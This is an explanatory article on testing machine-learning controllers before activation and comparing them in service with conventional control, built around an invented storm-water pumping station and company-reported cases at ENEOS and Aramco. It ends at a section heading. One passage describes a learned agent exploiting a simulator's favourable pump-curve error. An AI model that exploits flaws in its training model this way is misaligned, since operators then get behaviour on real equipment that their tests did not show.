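# Testing machine-learning controllers before activation and re-ranking them in service in safety-relevant infrastructure

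## What is a learned controller, and why compare it with conventional control?

A controller is a device or program that reads measurements from a physical system and adjusts the system in response. Engineers specify most controllers themselves, as rules, a formula with a few adjustable numbers, or an optimisation problem that a computer solves repeatedly. For a learned controller, a machine-learning algorithm fits the mapping from measurements to actions, using recorded data or a simulation. In some water works, gas plants, cooling systems and traffic networks, learned controllers now determine settings that conventional controllers used to determine.

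Activation is when a learned controller's outputs first act on the real system. Before then, the operator of such a system must judge whether the controller is fit to run at all. Afterwards, the operator must judge whether it is still the best one available, since conventional controllers could do the same job. Re-ranking means repeating that comparison in service and deciding again which controller runs the system. The term is not established in standards, and the practice draws on control engineering, statistics, reliability theory and regulation.

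### The plant and its feedback loop

Control engineers call the physical system being controlled the "plant". Skogestad, in *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements* (2023), describes control as using a plant's adjustable inputs to keep its outputs near their desired values, called setpoints, despite disturbances that nobody can adjust. Feedback means acting on the measured gap between output and setpoint. It works fairly well even when the engineer's model of the plant is somewhat wrong, because the resulting error shows up in the next measurement.

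In an invented example, a storm-water pumping station drains a low-lying district. Rain runs into an underground tank, and three electric pumps lift the water into a river. The tank level is the measurement and the rain is the disturbance. Every five minutes, a controller sets the total flow the pumps should deliver, with the objective of minimising energy use. If the tank level rises above 4.0 metres, water backs up into the streets, so 4.0 metres is a hard limit, a bound on the plant's state that the controller must not exceed however much energy that would save.

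Reducing the cost of pumping makes it harder to stay within the level limit, both here and in real stations. A fuller tank shortens the lift, so each cubic metre takes less energy to pump. Filipe, Bessa and colleagues (2019), in *Data-driven Predictive Energy Optimization in a Wastewater Pumping Station*, describe this trade-off at the Alcântara treatment works in Lisbon, where the existing rules keep the tank level within 10% of 6 metres. An alarm at 7.2 metres diverts part of the inflow past some treatment stages, and at 8 metres the tank overflows.

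Four candidates compete to run the invented station:

- the current rules, which are the incumbent, the controller in charge when the comparison begins
- the same rules with retuned thresholds
- model predictive control
- a learned controller

### Four kinds of controller

The simplest fixed rule switches a pump on at one level and off at a lower one, and leaves it unchanged in between. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) describes the trade-off for thermostats, which work the same way. A narrow gap between the two switching points keeps the swings small but switches the equipment more often, which wears it. Rules used in practice are longer. At Alcântara, for example, the second pump starts only when the first has reached its rated frequency, and the pump that has been idle longest starts first.

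A PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative) replaces switching with continuous adjustment. Its output u depends on the error e, the setpoint minus the measurement:

u = K · ( e + (1/Ti) · ∫ e dt + Td · de/dt )

Engineers tune the three numbers K, Ti and Td. With the proportional term alone, a lasting disturbance leaves a lasting error. This error equals the effect the disturbance would have without control, divided by one plus the product of K and the plant's gain. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues simulate a heated room in which that product is 8, so a 3-degree drop outdoors leaves the room 3/9, or 0.33, degrees off its setpoint. The integral term keeps growing until the error is gone, and the derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing. The formula contains no term for the plant's limits. According to *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for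 Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025), engineers in the chemical industry can respect a maximum temperature under PID only indirectly, through tuning.

Model predictive control (MPC) handles limits directly. At each step it uses a model of the plant to search for the sequence of actions that best meets its objective while staying within the limits. It applies the first action, takes a new measurement and solves the problem again. At the pumping station it could empty the tank ahead of a forecast storm. MPC enforces the limits on the modelled tank, so it protects the real one only as far as the model and the rain forecast are right. Skogestad considers the cost of obtaining and maintaining that model a disadvantage of MPC. MPC was common in refining and petrochemicals by the end of the 1980s but spread through other process industries much more slowly than people had expected.

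In reinforcement learning (RL), a training program tries actions, scores each with a number called a reward, and adjusts the controller to raise the expected sum of future rewards. Filipe and colleagues trained a neural network with two layers of 64 units. Its inputs are the tank level, the inflow, the state of each pump and inflow forecasts for the next 40 minutes, and its output is a power setting for each pump. Training took thousands of runs, far too many to carry out on working pumps, so the researchers used an emulated station that they had built from the plant's records.

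Their reward is a weighted sum of a term for tank level and a term for power, with more weight on the level because overflow matters more than electricity. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Optimization of Pumps in Water Distribution Systems* (2020) similarly treats a supply network's pressure limits as one term in a weighted sum. Neither reward enforces a hard limit, because a large enough saving can outweigh a small violation unless the weights are chosen to prevent it.

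These kinds are combined in practice. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues write that RL can tune a PID loop, replace it, work alongside MPC, or supply setpoints from a higher level. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) notes that many RL methods augment PID controllers rather than replace them. Gu, Hernandez and Burtenshaw (2026), who all work for Liveline Technologies, a company in the field, take this approach for reliability in *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their RL agent searches for good operating parameters, and a tuned PID controller then runs the process with them. Such a hybrid still needs testing, since a bad parameter does harm whatever its source, but an engineer can read the formula that acts on the plant.

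### What "deterministic alternative" means

A trained network with frozen weights is deterministic, meaning that it gives the same output whenever it gets the same input. It is therefore misleading to call conventional control the "deterministic alternative" to machine learning, as people sometimes do. Filipe and colleagues drew actions at random from a probability distribution during training so that the agent would explore, but used the distribution's mean when they evaluated the agent, which removed the element of chance. Chance returns only if the operator leaves the random draws on. If training continues in service, the same measurement may also lead to a different action a month later.

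The main difference between a conventional controller and a learned one is that engineers specified the conventional controller's behaviour and can analyse it. They can calculate the lasting error of a proportional loop with one division before building it. No comparable calculation gives the flow request that a trained network will produce at 3.6 metres in a worsening storm, so engineers have to run the network on each case.

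This is a difference of degree, because conventional controllers can also be hard to predict. MPC computes its outputs with an optimiser, and they are often impossible to predict by hand. Skogestad notes that a control system that switches between elements, even simple ones, may fall into sustained oscillation or behave chaotically. So "deterministic alternative" is best read as "conventional controller", and the argument for preferring one should rest on what engineers have actually analysed.

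### The layers of a plant

Large plants usually split control among several controllers. In a conference lecture, Skogestad (2022) describes the usual hierarchy: an optimisation layer updates economic targets about every hour, a supervisory layer acts over minutes, and a regulatory layer of PID loops acts over seconds. Each layer sends setpoints to the one below. As a rule of thumb, the upper layer should respond four to ten times more slowly than the lower. After four time constants, a simple loop has covered 98% of the distance to a new setpoint, so the upper layer can treat its last setpoint as reached. At the pumping station, the four candidates are alternatives for the supervisory layer. The PID loops that convert a requested flow into pump speeds stay the same whichever candidate is chosen.

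The protection layer is separate from the control system. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) distinguishes between trips and interlocks. Trips detect that the plant has left its safe operating range and bring it to a safe state. Interlocks block a dangerous command before it takes effect. Both should be sufficiently independent of the control system. The pumping station has a float switch at 3.8 metres, with its own wiring, that starts all three pumps at full speed regardless of the controller's commands.

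The controller above the protection layer affects safety as well as cost. HSE's *Functional safety* notes that basic control systems normally serve production rather than accident prevention, yet accidents often result from their failure. A controller can also make accidents more likely by making the protection act more often. Suppose the float switch fails on one demand in a hundred. If the level reaches the switch once in ten years under the current rules, an unprotected event should happen about once in 1,000 years. If a learned controller keeps the tank fuller, so that the level reaches the switch once a year, an unprotected event should happen about once in 100 years, even though the switch is as good as before and no component of the controller has failed.

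HSE therefore expects designers to consider the failure rates of ordinary control systems wherever these can raise the demand on protection. It does not allow anyone to claim a failure rate lower than 10⁻⁵ per hour, about one failure in eleven years of continuous running, for a control system outside the safety-related class. If an operator needs a lower rate to show that the risk is tolerable, the operator is relying on the controller for safety, and HSE classes it as safety-related. Whether the law calls it a "safety component" is a separate matter.

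A controller can also cause harm that protection equipment cannot prevent, by reducing the safety margin. Skogestad calls the distance that operators keep between a setpoint and a hard limit the "backoff". It costs money, so an optimising controller of any kind tends to shrink it. In a storm that raises the tank level by 2 centimetres a minute with every pump running, the station has 75 minutes before the streets flood if the level starts at 2.5 metres, but only 25 minutes if it starts at 3.5 metres. The float switch cannot make up for the lost storage, because the pumps are already running at full capacity.

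### Why one test is not enough

A learned controller may well improve on the rules in both respects. In a 90-day case study, Filipe and colleagues report 16.7% less electricity and 97% fewer high-level alarms than with the fixed 6-metre setpoint. They explain, plausibly, that a fixed setpoint keeps the same spare volume all year, while a controller with inflow forecasts can keep the tank fuller in dry weather and emptier in wet weather. But engineers could also write a rule that raises the setpoint in dry months, so a comparison with the fixed setpoint doesn't show how much of the gain required learning. This is the basic reason to include conventional candidates other than the incumbent in the contest.

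The test before activation is necessary because training optimises a reward inside a model of the plant, and both the reward and the model can be wrong. The emulated station at Alcântara had an average error of 4.3 centimetres in tank level and about 2.4% in pumped flow. Those errors are small, but Filipe and colleagues warn that if the fitted pump curve is wrong in the agent's favour at some point, the agent will exploit that error repeatedly and then perform differently on the real pumps. They constrained the model so that more power yields more flow, as in real pump curves. They also sensibly left out of the pump model every record from above 7.2 metres, because the diversion at that level distorts the measurements, but this left the model without data from the levels where the alarm sounds.

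Passing that test is only weak evidence of how well a controller will perform over the following year. Pumps wear, and more water reaches the drains as the district paves over its gardens. The controller may change too, since the plan for Alcântara is for the policy to keep learning once it runs the real station. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with partner agencies at home and in six other countries, lists model drift among the risks. A model drifts when it loses accuracy because its input data no longer resembles its training data or because the process around it has changed. Conventional controllers can also get worse, and Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues note that PID loops on changing plants need frequent retuning. Either type of controller can therefore lose its lead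 over the other.

### Test, activate, compare, keep or replace

CISA advises operators to begin on infrastructure meant for testing, then move to more realistic non-production systems that include real hardware, and only then to the production system. For the pumping station, the operator would first test the learned controller on simulated storms, then run it in shadow mode, where it receives live measurements but its outputs go to a log instead of the pumps. If the results are good enough, the operator activates it and keeps the current rules as the fallback, which takes over when the learned controller stops.

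The next step is comparison in service, for which the operator collects evidence on all four candidates under similar weather. The operator first eliminates any candidate that breached 4.0 metres, or that the evidence suggests would have breached it, regardless of its electricity bill. The operator then ranks the rest by energy per cubic metre pumped, decides whether to keep or replace the incumbent, and repeats the comparison after some interval.

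Fault monitoring is separate from comparing controllers, though both use the same logs. A monitor checks whether the running controller is currently within its safe bounds, and CISA recommends setting thresholds at which the plant defaults back to a non-AI system. A learned controller can stay within those bounds for years without triggering an alarm, even if retuned rules would have done the same job with less energy. The controller with the best record over the last year can also develop a fault at any time, and the operator cannot wait for the next comparison before stopping it.

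Certification differs from both because a certificate records that assessors found a system to meet a stated standard, and does not rank one controller against another. CISA cautions that AI systems may not meet the safety standards required for critical infrastructure, and that current international AI standards mostly address office and business IT. Even if the pumping station's learned controller ranked first in every comparison, that would not make it a certified safety system, and the float switch would still have to meet its own requirements.

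## What evidence is gathered before a learned controller is switched on?

Engineers gather this evidence in stages that bring the learned controller progressively closer to the real plant. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives a typical sequence: tests on scenarios held back from training, stress tests in a simulator, replay through a digital twin (a simulation of one particular plant), shadow mode, a limited release with guardrails, and full use only once engineers have tested the monitoring and the procedure for switching back to the old controller. Engineers can also test the controller on the real control hardware and have operators enter its advice by hand for a period. The early stages cost little and put nobody at risk, but their results are only as good as the model of the plant. The later stages use the plant itself, so the conditions they cover depend on the weather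 during the test.

### Simulation and replay

In a simulation, the learned controller acts on a modelled plant, and the plant's response becomes the controller's next measurement. Engineers can watch the effects of its actions build up over hours, test severe storms without putting a real district at risk, and run every candidate through the same storm.

Simulated tests can also include the imperfections of real equipment. *State-Space Model-Enabled Reinforcement Learning for Magnetic Configuration Control on EXL-50U* (2026) describes such a test of a controller that holds a plasma in place in an experimental fusion device. In a half-second simulation without added noise or delay, the controller kept the plasma's radial position within 5 millimetres of the target. The researchers then added measurement noise with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres and a feedback delay of 2 milliseconds.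 Control stayed stable, with moderate oscillation in the vertical position. The paper gives the test's purpose as eliminating "obvious policy errors" before using hardware, which is a fair description of what simulation can do. Its conclusion that the results confirm the controller's suitability for the device is a much stronger claim than that, because the test covered only the noise and delay that the researchers had thought to add.

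The choice of test conditions matters at least as much as the number of runs. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) examines driving controllers, which are typically trained on one road surface and from one starting state. A controller looks highly reliable when tested under those conditions. The researchers derived a wider set of conditions from the ways the manoeuvre can physically fail, and the acceptance rate fell to 16.9% over 1,152 simulated trials. That percentage depends on how severe the chosen conditions were, so it does not predict how often controllers would fail on real roads, let alone in pumping stations. The method can still be used at the invented storm-water station, where engineers would list the ways the tank can overflow (a pump trips, a screen blocks, a level sensor sticks, the forecast misses a storm) and vary those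 conditions, whether or not they appeared in training.

Running more simulated storms will not expose an error that they all share, such as the overly optimistic pump curve that worried Filipe and colleagues. If engineers test the agent on the same model it was trained on, the error that distorted its training will also inflate its test results. Testing on a separate model built from other records gives some protection.

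Replay runs the learned controller on measurements recorded at the plant. When Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, prepared a learned controller for a chemical plant, the project team used past operating data to check whether it was stable and what it did when problems occurred. A replay can reveal an absurd output during a real pump failure, or a dependence on a sensor that is often out of service. But the recorded measurements resulted from the incumbent's actions. If the learned controller would have pumped less at noon, the level recorded at 12:05 is still the one that the incumbent's pumping produced.

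Such records can also mislead a model fitted to them, as Lippi (2026) explains in *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*. The incumbent reacts to the state of the plant, which unmeasured disturbances affect, so its actions and the disturbances are correlated in the record. If the station's log contains no rain data, for example, it will show high pump flow whenever the tank is filling fast, and a carelessly fitted model could treat the pumping as the cause of the filling. More records of the same kind don't fix the problem. A very good incumbent makes it worse, because a plant that always stays near its setpoint yields little information about how it behaves elsewhere.

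### Real hardware and shadow mode

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the learned controller runs on the computer it will use in service, which exchanges signals with a simulated plant in real time. Engineers can pull out a cable, freeze a sensor reading or overload the processor to see whether the fallback takes over in time. They may find that outputs arrive late, or that the controller sends requests in litres per second to pumps that are set up for cubic metres per hour. They learn nothing new about how the plant behaves, because it is still simulated.

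In 2019, Yokogawa tried its learning algorithm on a training rig with three connected water tanks, where devices disturb the flow at random and the controller has to regulate the level in the lowest tank. The rig has real lags and sensor noise, but it is a different plant from the one the controller will eventually run.

Shadow mode gives the learned controller live measurements for the first time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls it passive, in contrast to an A/B test, where the new controller handles a share of the work. The shadow log shows how the controller responds to missing and stale readings, and how often and in what circumstances its outputs differ from the incumbent's. If the controller would have left the pumps off at 3.9 metres in a storm, the engineers have decisive evidence against it without causing a flood.

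The log records the action the learned controller would have taken, but not its consequence. Suppose the invented station's tank has a floor area of 200 square metres and the level is 3.0 metres. The current rules request 300 litres a second, while the learned controller, in shadow mode, requests 100. Five minutes later, the level has fallen to 2.9 metres under the current rules. The learned controller would have left another 60 cubic metres in the tank, putting the level at 3.2 metres. Its next measurement is still 2.9, so it is never tested on the fuller tank it would have produced. Engineers can calculate the 3.2 metres, but that again relies on a model.

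Small disagreements matter too, because a feedback loop accumulates them. Lippi derives the general result, and a simple case shows the idea. Suppose the loop carries a fraction φ of any deviation over from one step to the next, and the controller's error adds a push d at every step. The deviation settles at

Δx = d / (1 − φ)

With φ = 0.9, a push of 1 centimetre per step produces a standing error of 10 centimetres, but shadow mode records only the push. Near the best operating point, the performance loss grows with the square of the deviation. Lippi acknowledges that the analysis holds only near the intended operating point, and the supporting experiments use a simulated oscillator. The proposed remedy is to let the network keep learning slowly in service, with a conventional controller underneath to keep the loop stable. This may well restore performance, but the controller in service is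 then no longer the one the engineers tested.

### Advice by hand and limited authority

Next, the controller can propose settings to an operator, who enters those he or she agrees with. The plant now responds to the controller's choices, and the next measurements reflect them. The operator's refusals also help engineers see where the controller departs from experience.

This stage tests only the proposals that operators accept. If they refuse the most extreme tenth, good results are partly due to the operators' judgment, and the effects of the refused proposals remain unknown. Entering settings by hand works for a process whose valves move every 15 minutes, but is too slow for a control loop that acts every second.

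Activation removes the person between the controller and the equipment, but engineers can limit what the controller is able to do at first. In *Sim2Real-AD* (2026), a self-driving car's learned controller could issue commands corresponding to speeds of up to 35 kilometres per hour, but a safety layer held the car to 15 in the first road tests. Such tests show the real effects of the controller's commands within narrow limits. They reveal little about higher speeds, because braking distance grows with the square of speed and is more than five times as long at 35 as at 15. The safety layer can also hide faults. If the controller keeps commanding 35 and the car is held to 15, the smooth driving is partly due to the safety layer, so engineers should log the controller's original commands as well as the values applied.

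Software companies take a similar first step when they give a new version to a small share of users, which they call a canary release. An operator can't divide one tank between two controllers, so the trial has to be limited by time, by range or by section of the plant instead. At the pumping station, the learned controller might begin on dry days only, with a flow within 10% of what the rules would set. Each time the operator widens those limits, it is a new test.

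### The ENEOS and Fadhili cases, as the companies tell them

Yokogawa supplied the learned controller in both cases below. The figures come from the companies themselves, and Yokogawa cites no independent check of them.

ENEOS Materials, whose business belonged to JSR when the project began, purifies butadiene for synthetic rubber in a distillation column at Yokkaichi, Japan. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Yokogawa-sponsored article, operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible in place of steam. The company chose this column because PID loops and model-based control had failed to automate it.

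The project team first trained the controller by reinforcement learning on a simulator of the plant. Engineers then examined its behaviour on plant data, and sent the controller back for more training if they couldn't explain what it did or if the energy benefit was unclear. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted. Closed-loop control then ran for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Control Global reports no manual takeover and no off-specification product during that period. Rule-based limits constrained the controller's outputs, the existing alarms and interlocks remained active, and operators could stop the controller and return to conventional operation.

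Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS had formally adopted the learned controller after a field test of almost a year. Control Global reports that it has been in use for more than four years and uses about 40% less steam than manual control. ENEOS had been using manual control, so this was the relevant comparison for the company, but it doesn't show how the learned controller would compare with a newly designed conventional one.

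Staff interviewed in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* said that during the 35-day test, operators telephoned a colleague several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. These calls came after the months of hand-entered advice, which suggests that the advice stage had not shown operators everything the controller would do. In April 2022, a modified version replaced the controller used in the test. Yokogawa doesn't say which stages the new version went through, so the test's 840 hours are direct evidence only about its predecessor. One answer in the interviews puts the controller's reliability at "100%", which is best taken as an expression of confidence, since no 840-hour run could establish such a figure.

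At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several learned controllers, trained with the same algorithm as at Yokkaichi, run the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas with an amine solvent. Yokogawa (2025) reports that the controllers were introduced in three phases, taking over one section after another until they ran the core process. Its engineers trained and evaluated them on a simulator, then connected them to the plant's existing control system so that its safety functions still applied. Engineer Live's *AI agency*, a trade-press retelling, adds that the simulator tests covered a wide range of disturbances and behaviour at the operating boundaries. Neither account mentions shadow mode or a period when operators entered the controllers' advice by hand.

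Yokogawa reports 10% to 15% less amine and steam, around 5% less power and far fewer manual interventions. It calls these initial results and says that a detailed evaluation is under way. It gives neither the baseline nor the period, so a reader can't tell how much of the saving came from the controllers rather than, say, cooler weather or a different gas composition. The controllers were trained in a simulator, which is itself a model of the plant, and its errors may have passed into them. Engineer Live's claim that the algorithm finds control strategies "without predefined models" is therefore true only in a narrow sense.

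### Estimating performance from the incumbent's records

Replay and shadow mode do not show what would have happened if the learned controller had been in charge. Off-policy evaluation uses statistical methods to estimate this from records made under the incumbent controller. In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is the rule a controller uses to choose its actions.

Write π(a|s) for the probability that the learned controller chooses action a when the plant is in state s, and π₀(a|s) for the same probability under the incumbent. Take n recorded stretches of operation, called trajectories, and let Rᵢ be the total score of trajectory i, for example for energy saved. The importance-weighted estimate of the learned controller's average score is

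V = (1/n) · Σᵢ wᵢ · Rᵢ

where the weight wᵢ is the product, over all decisions t in the trajectory, of π(aₜ|sₜ) / π₀(aₜ|sₜ).

Suppose the incumbent tosses a coin between high and low flow, and the learned controller would always choose low. For a single decision, a low-flow record gets weight 1/0.5 = 2 and a high-flow record gets weight 0. The weighted average then estimates how well low flow performs on average. The plant responds to a given flow in the same way under both controllers, so its behaviour cancels out of the weights. The method's main advantage is that it therefore needs no model of the plant.

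The method requires knowing the probability of each action under the incumbent. *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) lists this requirement among the method's drawbacks. At Yokkaichi the incumbent was a team of operators, and nobody could have written down their probabilities. Fixed rules pose a different problem because their probabilities, though known, are 1 for the action taken and 0 for all others.

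Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, point out that the formula never divides by zero, because an action with probability zero never enters the record. The missing actions do cause bias. Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies*, give an example from websites that rank items for users. The old system always shows the same one of six possible orderings, and the new system would show that ordering 10% of the time. There is no data on the other 90% of the new system's behaviour, and the estimator in effect scores it as zero.

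If zero is the worst possible score, the estimate comes out too low, which is at least cautious. But if an operator scores energy cost, zero is the best possible result, and the estimate is too favourable to actions that nobody has tried. When both controllers are deterministic, a trajectory has weight 1 if they would have agreed at every step and weight 0 otherwise, so the estimate uses only data from periods when the learned controller would have changed nothing.

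Having the incumbent sometimes choose at random fixes this in principle. Suppose it has five flow settings and picks one uniformly at random in 10% of its decisions. Its preferred setting then has probability 0.92 and each of the others 0.1/5 = 0.02. If the learned controller is certain to choose one of the other settings, the weight for that decision is 1/0.02 = 50. Three such decisions in a row have a combined weight of 50 × 50 × 50 = 125,000.

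Decisions are made every five minutes, so three in a row take a quarter of an hour. The incumbent will choose the right three settings by chance in one quarter-hour out of 125,000, or about once in three and a half years, and that quarter-hour then counts 125,000 times in the sum. Long trajectories are unusable even where the controllers agree, because the chance that the incumbent keeps to its preferred setting for a whole day of 288 decisions is 0.92²⁸⁸, about 4 in 100 billion.

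Plant operators may refuse to randomise. *Breaking Determinism* (2025), on auctions for online advertising, notes that business or performance constraints often rule out randomisation in live systems. Random pump settings in a storm would be much harder to defend. An operator could randomise among safe settings on dry days, but would learn only about dry days. Tanaka and colleagues avoid the problem by using the randomness in what users click on, but pumps have no equivalent.

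### Model-based estimates, fitted values and lower bounds

The usual alternative is to fit a model of the plant to the records and run the learned controller in it. *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2019) calls this the go-to method among those that avoid importance weights. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) notes that the estimates vary relatively little from one set of records to another but are good only if the model is accurate.

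A doubly robust estimate combines the two approaches by starting from the model's prediction and adding an importance-weighted correction for the model's errors on the recorded actions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that the result is unbiased if either the incumbent's probabilities are known or the model is correct. In plants with fixed rules the probabilities are known, but importance weighting still works only for actions the incumbent has tried. An untried action has no recorded error to correct, so the estimate relies on the model's prediction alone.

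Fitted-value estimation does without an explicit plant model. It fits a function Q(s, a), the expected total score from taking action a in state s and leaving the learned controller in charge from then on. Starting from a rough guess, a program repeatedly refits Q so that on every recorded step

Q(s, a) ≈ r + γ · Q(s′, π(s′))

Here r is the score for the step, s′ is the state that followed, π(s′) is the action the learned controller would choose there, and γ is a number of at most 1 that discounts later scores. Standard guarantees for the method assume "Bellman completeness", which means that the family of functions from which the program picks Q can represent the target of every refit. Otherwise the error from one round feeds into the next. *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (2026) is one attempt to do without that assumption. The method also assumes that the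 records cover the states and actions the learned controller would lead to. If the incumbent never let the tank rise above 3.2 metres, the value of Q at 3.6 metres is an extrapolation.

Each of these methods produces a single number, but an operator deciding whether to activate a controller also needs to know how far that number could be wrong. Thomas and colleagues wrote in 2015 that existing methods for sequences of decisions gave no confidence bounds. Their paper introduced high-confidence off-policy evaluation, which computes a lower bound on the new controller's average score at a chosen confidence level, such as 95%.

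The difficulty is the enormous weights. Thomas and colleagues used a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill, with 100,000 recorded trajectories of up to 20 steps and scores scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The average weighted score was 0.191, but the largest was about 316 and the largest possible was about 2.5 billion. A classical inequality that depends on the largest possible value gave a 95% lower bound of −5,831,000, which is valid but too low to be useful. They therefore capped every weighted score at a threshold, in this case around 100. Capping can only reduce the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a valid lower bound on the original. They chose the threshold using a twentieth of the data, computed the bound on the rest, and obtained a lower bound of 0.154.

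This method still needs a great deal of data. Thomas and colleagues ran their second experiment on a simulator fitted to a large company's website, where a new rule for choosing advertisements got 0.086 clicks per visitor, against 0.0765 for the old one. They needed 2 million trajectories of 20 decisions each to establish with 95% confidence that the new rule was any improvement. The website has hundreds of thousands of visitors a day, but a pumping station whose controller makes a decision every five minutes produces about 5,300 such trajectories a year and would need some 380 years. This comparison is rough, because the amount of data required depends on how much the two controllers differ, but it shows why the method suits websites better than waterworks.

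*Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) likewise describes these bounds as too demanding when data are scarce, and proposes an approximate substitute. In outline, the researcher resamples the records many times, fits a new model to each sample, and takes a low value from the spread of estimates as the bound. The spread reflects how much the estimate would vary with other records of the same kind, but not any error that all the refitted models share, such as one caused by having no data from above 3.2 metres. For a plant with fixed rules, then, off-policy evaluation still depends mostly on the quality of a model. The bounds also apply only to average scores, which a rare flood may hardly affect.

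### Turning the evidence into a decision

Deciding whether to activate the controller requires a standard for how much evidence is enough. That standard should be set before the results arrive, because engineers who have spent a year on a controller can easily find reasons to excuse a near miss. *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, presents a method that includes such a standard. The user chooses a performance floor and an error probability δ, and the algorithm ensures that the probability of returning a policy below the floor is at most δ.

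For the pumping station, the operator might write down criteria like these:

- in an agreed set of simulated storms, some with a failed pump, the level never reaches 4.0 metres, and it reaches the float switch no more often than under the current rules
- on the real hardware, the fallback takes over within one five-minute step after the loss of any single signal
- in three months of shadow mode, no request falls outside the pumps' range, and engineers can explain every large disagreement with the rules
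- whenever engineers stop the learned controller in a simulated storm, the current rules can still keep the level below 4.0 metres.

It is easy to forget to test the state in which a learned controller hands back control. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* judges each trial both by whether the manoeuvre succeeded while the controller was active and by whether the car was recoverable when the controller handed it back. Similarly, a learned controller that hands back a nearly full tank during a downpour leaves the fallback to deal with the problem.

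When a criterion concerns a success rate, the operator also has to decide how many trials to run. Jiang and Yang (2026), who are independent researchers, propose a rule for this in *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*. Their evidence comes entirely from a simplified two-dimensional landing simulator, a setting far from water or gas.

Each simulated landing, or rollout, counts as safe only if position, speed, pitch and ground contact are all within tolerance. Before any trials, Jiang and Yang treat every value of p, the unknown probability of a safe landing, as equally likely (a Beta(1, 1) prior). After S safe and F unsafe landings, Bayes' rule turns this into a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution. From it they calculate q, the probability that p is at least 0.95. They approve the controller if q reaches 0.95, reject it if q falls to 0.05,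 and otherwise run another landing, with a minimum of 30 landings and a maximum of 100.

They applied the rule to 12 controllers, all snapshots from the training of two reinforcement-learning algorithms. It rejected nine after 30 to 32 landings, left two undecided at 100 and approved one. One of the undecided pair had landed safely 95.7% of the time. Comparing that rate with the 95% requirement alone would have led to approval, but q was only 0.573, little better than even odds. More training did not always improve a controller. One algorithm's snapshot after 7 million training steps landed safely 94.1% of the time, but its snapshot after 8 million did so only 87.2% of the time. Approval therefore has to apply to one frozen version, which is why the change of version at Yokkaichi matters.

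Some of the reported results don't fit the rule. Jiang and Yang report that the approved controller passed after 74 landings, but their formula gives approval after 58 landings if none fails and after 92 if one does, so 74 is impossible. The reported final value of q, 0.9645, does match 99 safe landings out of 100. Jiang and Yang also leave to later work how often the rule would approve a bad controller in repeated use. An operator could still use the rule, since anyone can recompute it, but should not rely on the reported savings in test runs.

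The calculation treats the landings as independent draws from a fixed range of conditions. Jiang and Yang stress that an approval holds only for that range, so a station approved on the storms of the last decade has no approval for heavier ones. A 95% requirement would be far too weak for a hard limit, since it allows a flood in one storm out of twenty. A 99.9% requirement under the same rule would take 2,994 simulated storms in a row without a breach. Whatever the required rate, the test does not compare the learned controller with the current rules. A controller that stays within the limit in 99% of storms could pass at 95% even if the current rules manage 99.9%.

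## Which baseline makes the comparison fair?

How well a learned controller compares depends heavily on the baseline. An engineer who wants it to look good can pick a weak baseline. Probably more often, engineers don't deliberately choose a baseline and just use whatever controller was already running or came with the simulator.

### Five baselines for one pumping station

Suppose the learned controller at the invented storm-water station uses 6% less energy per cubic metre than the current rules over one simulated year of rain. The operator can run other baselines through the same year. In the table, the current rules' energy use per cubic metre is set to 100, so the learned controller's is 94.

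| Baseline | What the comparison measures | Energy per cubic metre | Learned controller's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current rules as found | the saving from switching today | 100 | 6 points |
| Current rules, retuned | the saving that needs a new kind of controller | 97 | 3 points |
| Best fixed tank level, chosen in hindsight | the value of adjusting to conditions | 96 | 2 points |
| MPC | what learning adds to planning with a model | 95 | 1 point |
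| Doing nothing | how hard the test is | – | breaches 4.0 metres |

The comparison with the current rules as found matters for the budget because it shows that the operator would save 6% by switching. But engineers may have chosen the thresholds when the station opened and never reviewed them. If they now spend a week adjusting them, and let the tank stand fuller in dry weather, the same rules use 97 instead of 100, so half of the saving doesn't need machine learning.

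Model predictive control (MPC) with the same rain forecast uses 95, so learning can account for only 1 point of the saving. A difference that small might be due to chance variation in the weather. Even if it is real, the operator has to decide whether it justifies a controller that engineers find harder to analyse.

The best fixed level in hindsight is the single tank level that would have used the least energy over the year without a breach. Operators could not have chosen it in advance, because it depends on the year's weather. Still, if a controller that adjusts the pumps every five minutes does worse than this fixed level, the operator has reason to doubt that the adjustments are worth much. A fixed level is hardest to beat in a year of steady weather, so the comparison should cover varied years.

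The do-nothing baseline leaves the pumps off until the float switch starts them at 3.8 metres. In the heaviest storms the level then passes 4.0 metres within minutes, so the station can't be run this way, but the baseline shows how many of the test storms needed a controller. If the float switch alone handles 95 storms out of 100, a candidate that handles 96 adds very little.

An operator who is only deciding whether to switch to a learned controller can use the current rules as the baseline. Anyone who claims that the saving is due to learning has to show that the learned controller outperforms the strongest conventional controller available.

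### How much a weak baseline can hide

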